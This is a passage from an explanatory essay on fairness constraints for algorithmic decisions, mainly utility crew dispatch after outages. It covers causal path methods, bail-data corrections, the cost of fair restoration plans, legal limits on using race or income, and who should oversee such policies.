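Another approach is to restrict the reasons for a difference between groups and accept whatever difference remains. Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2018), in *Learning Optimal Fair Policies*, use the example of a child welfare hotline. Race should not directly affect whether the agency sends a caseworker, but it might be acceptable for race to affect the decision through its association with some behaviour that predicts abuse. They draw these influences as paths in a causal diagram and mark some as forbidden. The learner then works with the closest version of the data in which the forbidden paths have no effect.

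In a simulation by Nabi and colleagues, the best unrestricted policy scored 7.22 and the fair one 6.10, against 4.82 for the decisions in the data, so the fair policy gave up a little under half the possible improvement. They also used records of 5,278 people scored by COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending. For most settings, their fair policy narrowed the racial gap in jailing but did not close it, because they allowed race to have an effect through prior convictions. The fairness rule did not determine how harsh the policy should be overall. When they set the penalty for releasing someone who reoffended at more than three times the penalty for jailing a person, both the fair and unrestricted policies jailed more people than in the data.

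Later work makes such policies easier to calculate. Nabi and Benkeser (2024), in *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, derive exact formulas for fair predictions, and *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) shows that linear programming can find the best policy if the relevant distribution is known. The harder problem is drawing the right causal diagram and deciding which paths to forbid. For a utility, low income might lead to fewer reports and so to a later repair, which few people would defend. Low income might also lead to older equipment and so to a longer repair. It is much harder to decide whether crews may postpone a repair that is long because of past underinvestment.

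Misleading inputs can cause the same problem in medicine. *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a programme that used patients' reports of pain to ration calls with a counsellor. Research has found that Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions despite greater sensitivity to pain, so a policy learned from these reports could give them fewer calls. As with the surnames at St George's, deleting ethnicity from the data would not remove the bias.

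Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, correct inputs like these directly, using the New York bail records. They estimate how much each input differs between Black and white defendants who would behave the same way if released, and subtract that difference:

corrected input = input − Γ × (1 if the defendant is Black, 0 otherwise)

Γ is the average difference in that input between the two groups at the same level of misconduct. They estimate Γ by the same extrapolation from lenient judges as in their earlier bail study. A conventional program rated Black defendants 2.5 percentage points riskier than white defendants who would have behaved the same way. The corrected program removed that difference and reduced average squared error by 12.1%. Accuracy improved because the corrected program accounts for the missing outcomes of detained defendants,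 so a fairness correction alone would probably not give a utility the same improvement.

The calculation would be easier for outages, because smart meters can show who has lost power. In the two-district example, A sends 160 more reports than B at the same level of need, and subtracting 160 from A's count makes the two counts equal.

### A constraint is also an objective

These methods replace the dispatchers' priority with the engineers', because someone has to choose the groups, the acceptable gap and the period over which to measure it. The period matters because, if one crew has a day-long repair to make in each of two districts, one district waits a day longer after any single storm. Choosing the order by coin toss makes the waits equal only over many storms.

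Declaring the priority lets other people see these choices and work out their effects, as in the table of four priorities. Customers in A can then object to waiting an extra 1.9 days so that customers in B wait 0.7 days less, which they could not have done if the priority had been an unwritten habit.

### What fairness costs in speed

In the Tallahassee simulation, outages became shorter and more equal because the city's restoration order was far from the fastest. A utility that already uses the fastest order can only slow restoration by changing it. *Restoring Power Fairly* (Mao, Mehrani and colleagues, 2026) measured this slowdown on a standard test network with 33 connection points over 24 hours.

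The cheapest plan left one isolated area without power for 17 hours. A plan that did as much as possible for the worst-served location repaired that area's line earlier and shortened the blackout to 10 hours, but other customers lost more power. This plan cost 52% more, although it served only about 6% less electricity in total. Some other fair plans cost up to 88% more.

When Mao and colleagues capped the extra cost at 25%, 40% or 50%, the plans that aimed for equal service all cost only 8.64% more than the cheapest plan. Their figures imply that the worst-served location received the equivalent of about 7 hours of full service under the cheapest plan, 10 under the capped plans and 14 under the plan that gave that location priority. The first three extra hours therefore added about 9% of the cheapest plan's cost, and the next four added another 44%.

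The model could also help vulnerable customers without changing the crews' repair schedule. Where local solar panels and batteries could supply only part of an area, it could direct more of their power to vulnerable locations. But the vulnerability scores were random numbers from 1 to 5, so the results are weak evidence of how much restoration would slow in a real city that gave these customers priority. A utility would need to repeat the calculation for its own network before choosing a limit, since restoring power slightly more slowly may achieve much of what it wants.

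### Using income or race

The law may also prevent a utility from using some of these methods. Arnold and colleagues argue that under American discrimination law, a conventional program can be unlawful because it gives different average scores to groups that would behave alike, while a corrected program can be unlawful because it explicitly uses race to prevent that difference. They consider it unclear whether their own method is lawful.

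Dispatch may raise similar questions. American courts allow government bodies, including city-owned utilities, to classify people by race only in narrow circumstances, but are much more lenient about classifying them by income. Private utilities face different rules, and state laws commonly forbid utilities to give any customer an unreasonable preference. Whether extra weight for poorer districts is unreasonable could depend on the state and on the evidence of need.

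A utility can avoid much of this difficulty by correcting the cause of the unequal waits. Using meters to count customers, or adjusting for reporting rates, requires no data on anyone's income or race. If the waits are still unequal, the utility will have better evidence that a further measure is necessary.

### Knowledge that dispatchers would lose

A limit on the gap in average waits between districts could also stop dispatchers from acting on good local knowledge, such as which tower block houses many elderly tenants. Dispatchers could still choose which fault in each district comes first, which reduces the loss. Some of their knowledge can also become an input to the policy, such as a field for buildings with lifts.

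For the rest, the utility could let dispatchers overrule the policy if they record a reason. The loyalist could use these overrides too. If a policy chose between A and B by coin toss and dispatchers overruled 80% of its decisions to start in B, the crew would go to A first 90% of the time, as before. But the utility would now have a record of every exception, which the original log did not provide. Overrides for good local reasons should occur in both districts, though not always equally often, whereas favouritism would show up as many overrides in one direction with weak or repetitive reasons.

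### Who decides the order

No single American authority decides whose power comes back first. State commissions regulate investor-owned utilities, city governments oversee municipal ones, and elected boards run customer-owned cooperatives. Federal regulators mainly oversee interstate transmission and wholesale markets, so the federal list of restoration steps describes common practice and is not binding. States can give some facilities priority by law, as Texas does for hospitals and police stations, but utilities and their dispatchers usually decide the order among ordinary neighbourhoods.

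In January 2025, the federal government rescinded Justice40, an initiative that aimed to direct 40% of the benefits of certain federal spending to disadvantaged communities. Lim and colleagues report that the 2021 infrastructure law that funds grid improvements was still in effect as of May 2026, and that several states, including Florida, California and Illinois, require utilities to consider equity when they plan for resilience. Such plans typically cover decisions like which lines to strengthen or bury, so a utility could meet the requirement without changing the order in which it sends out crews.

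This leaves oversight incomplete, which would matter more under a trained policy. A dispatcher's priority affects the storms that dispatcher works, but a number like d could affect every storm for years, and an engineer might set it without asking anyone. Nabi and colleagues say that policymakers, legal experts, bioethicists or the public should help decide which influences to forbid. Before the storm season, a state commission or city council could approve the permitted gap, the groups it covers and the acceptable reasons for exceptions. It could also require the utility to publish each district's waits after the season.
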